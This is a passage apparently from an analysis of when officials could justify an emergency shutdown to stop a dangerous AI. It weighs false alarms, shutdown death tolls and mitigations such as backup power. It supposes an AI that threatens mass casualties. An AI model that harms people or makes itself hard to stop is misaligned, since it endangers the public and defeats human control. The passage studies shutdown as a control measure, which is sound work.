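This threshold does not by itself justify shutting everything down at the first alarm, because nobody could reliably tell a one in 400 chance from a one in 4,000 chance during an emergency. Acting at one in 400 would also mean about 400 false alarms for every real threat, and those shutdowns would kill as many people in total as the AI would have. If a shutdown had only a 10 percent chance of stopping the AI, the threshold would rise to about one in 40.

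A shutdown's death toll is easier to change than any of these probabilities. If backup power, stored medicines and protected water pumps cut the toll from 2 million to 200,000, officials could act on evidence a tenth as strong and still expect to save lives. A mistaken shutdown would also kill far fewer people. Stopping the AI in its first data centre might kill nobody, if no hospital or emergency service relied on that building.
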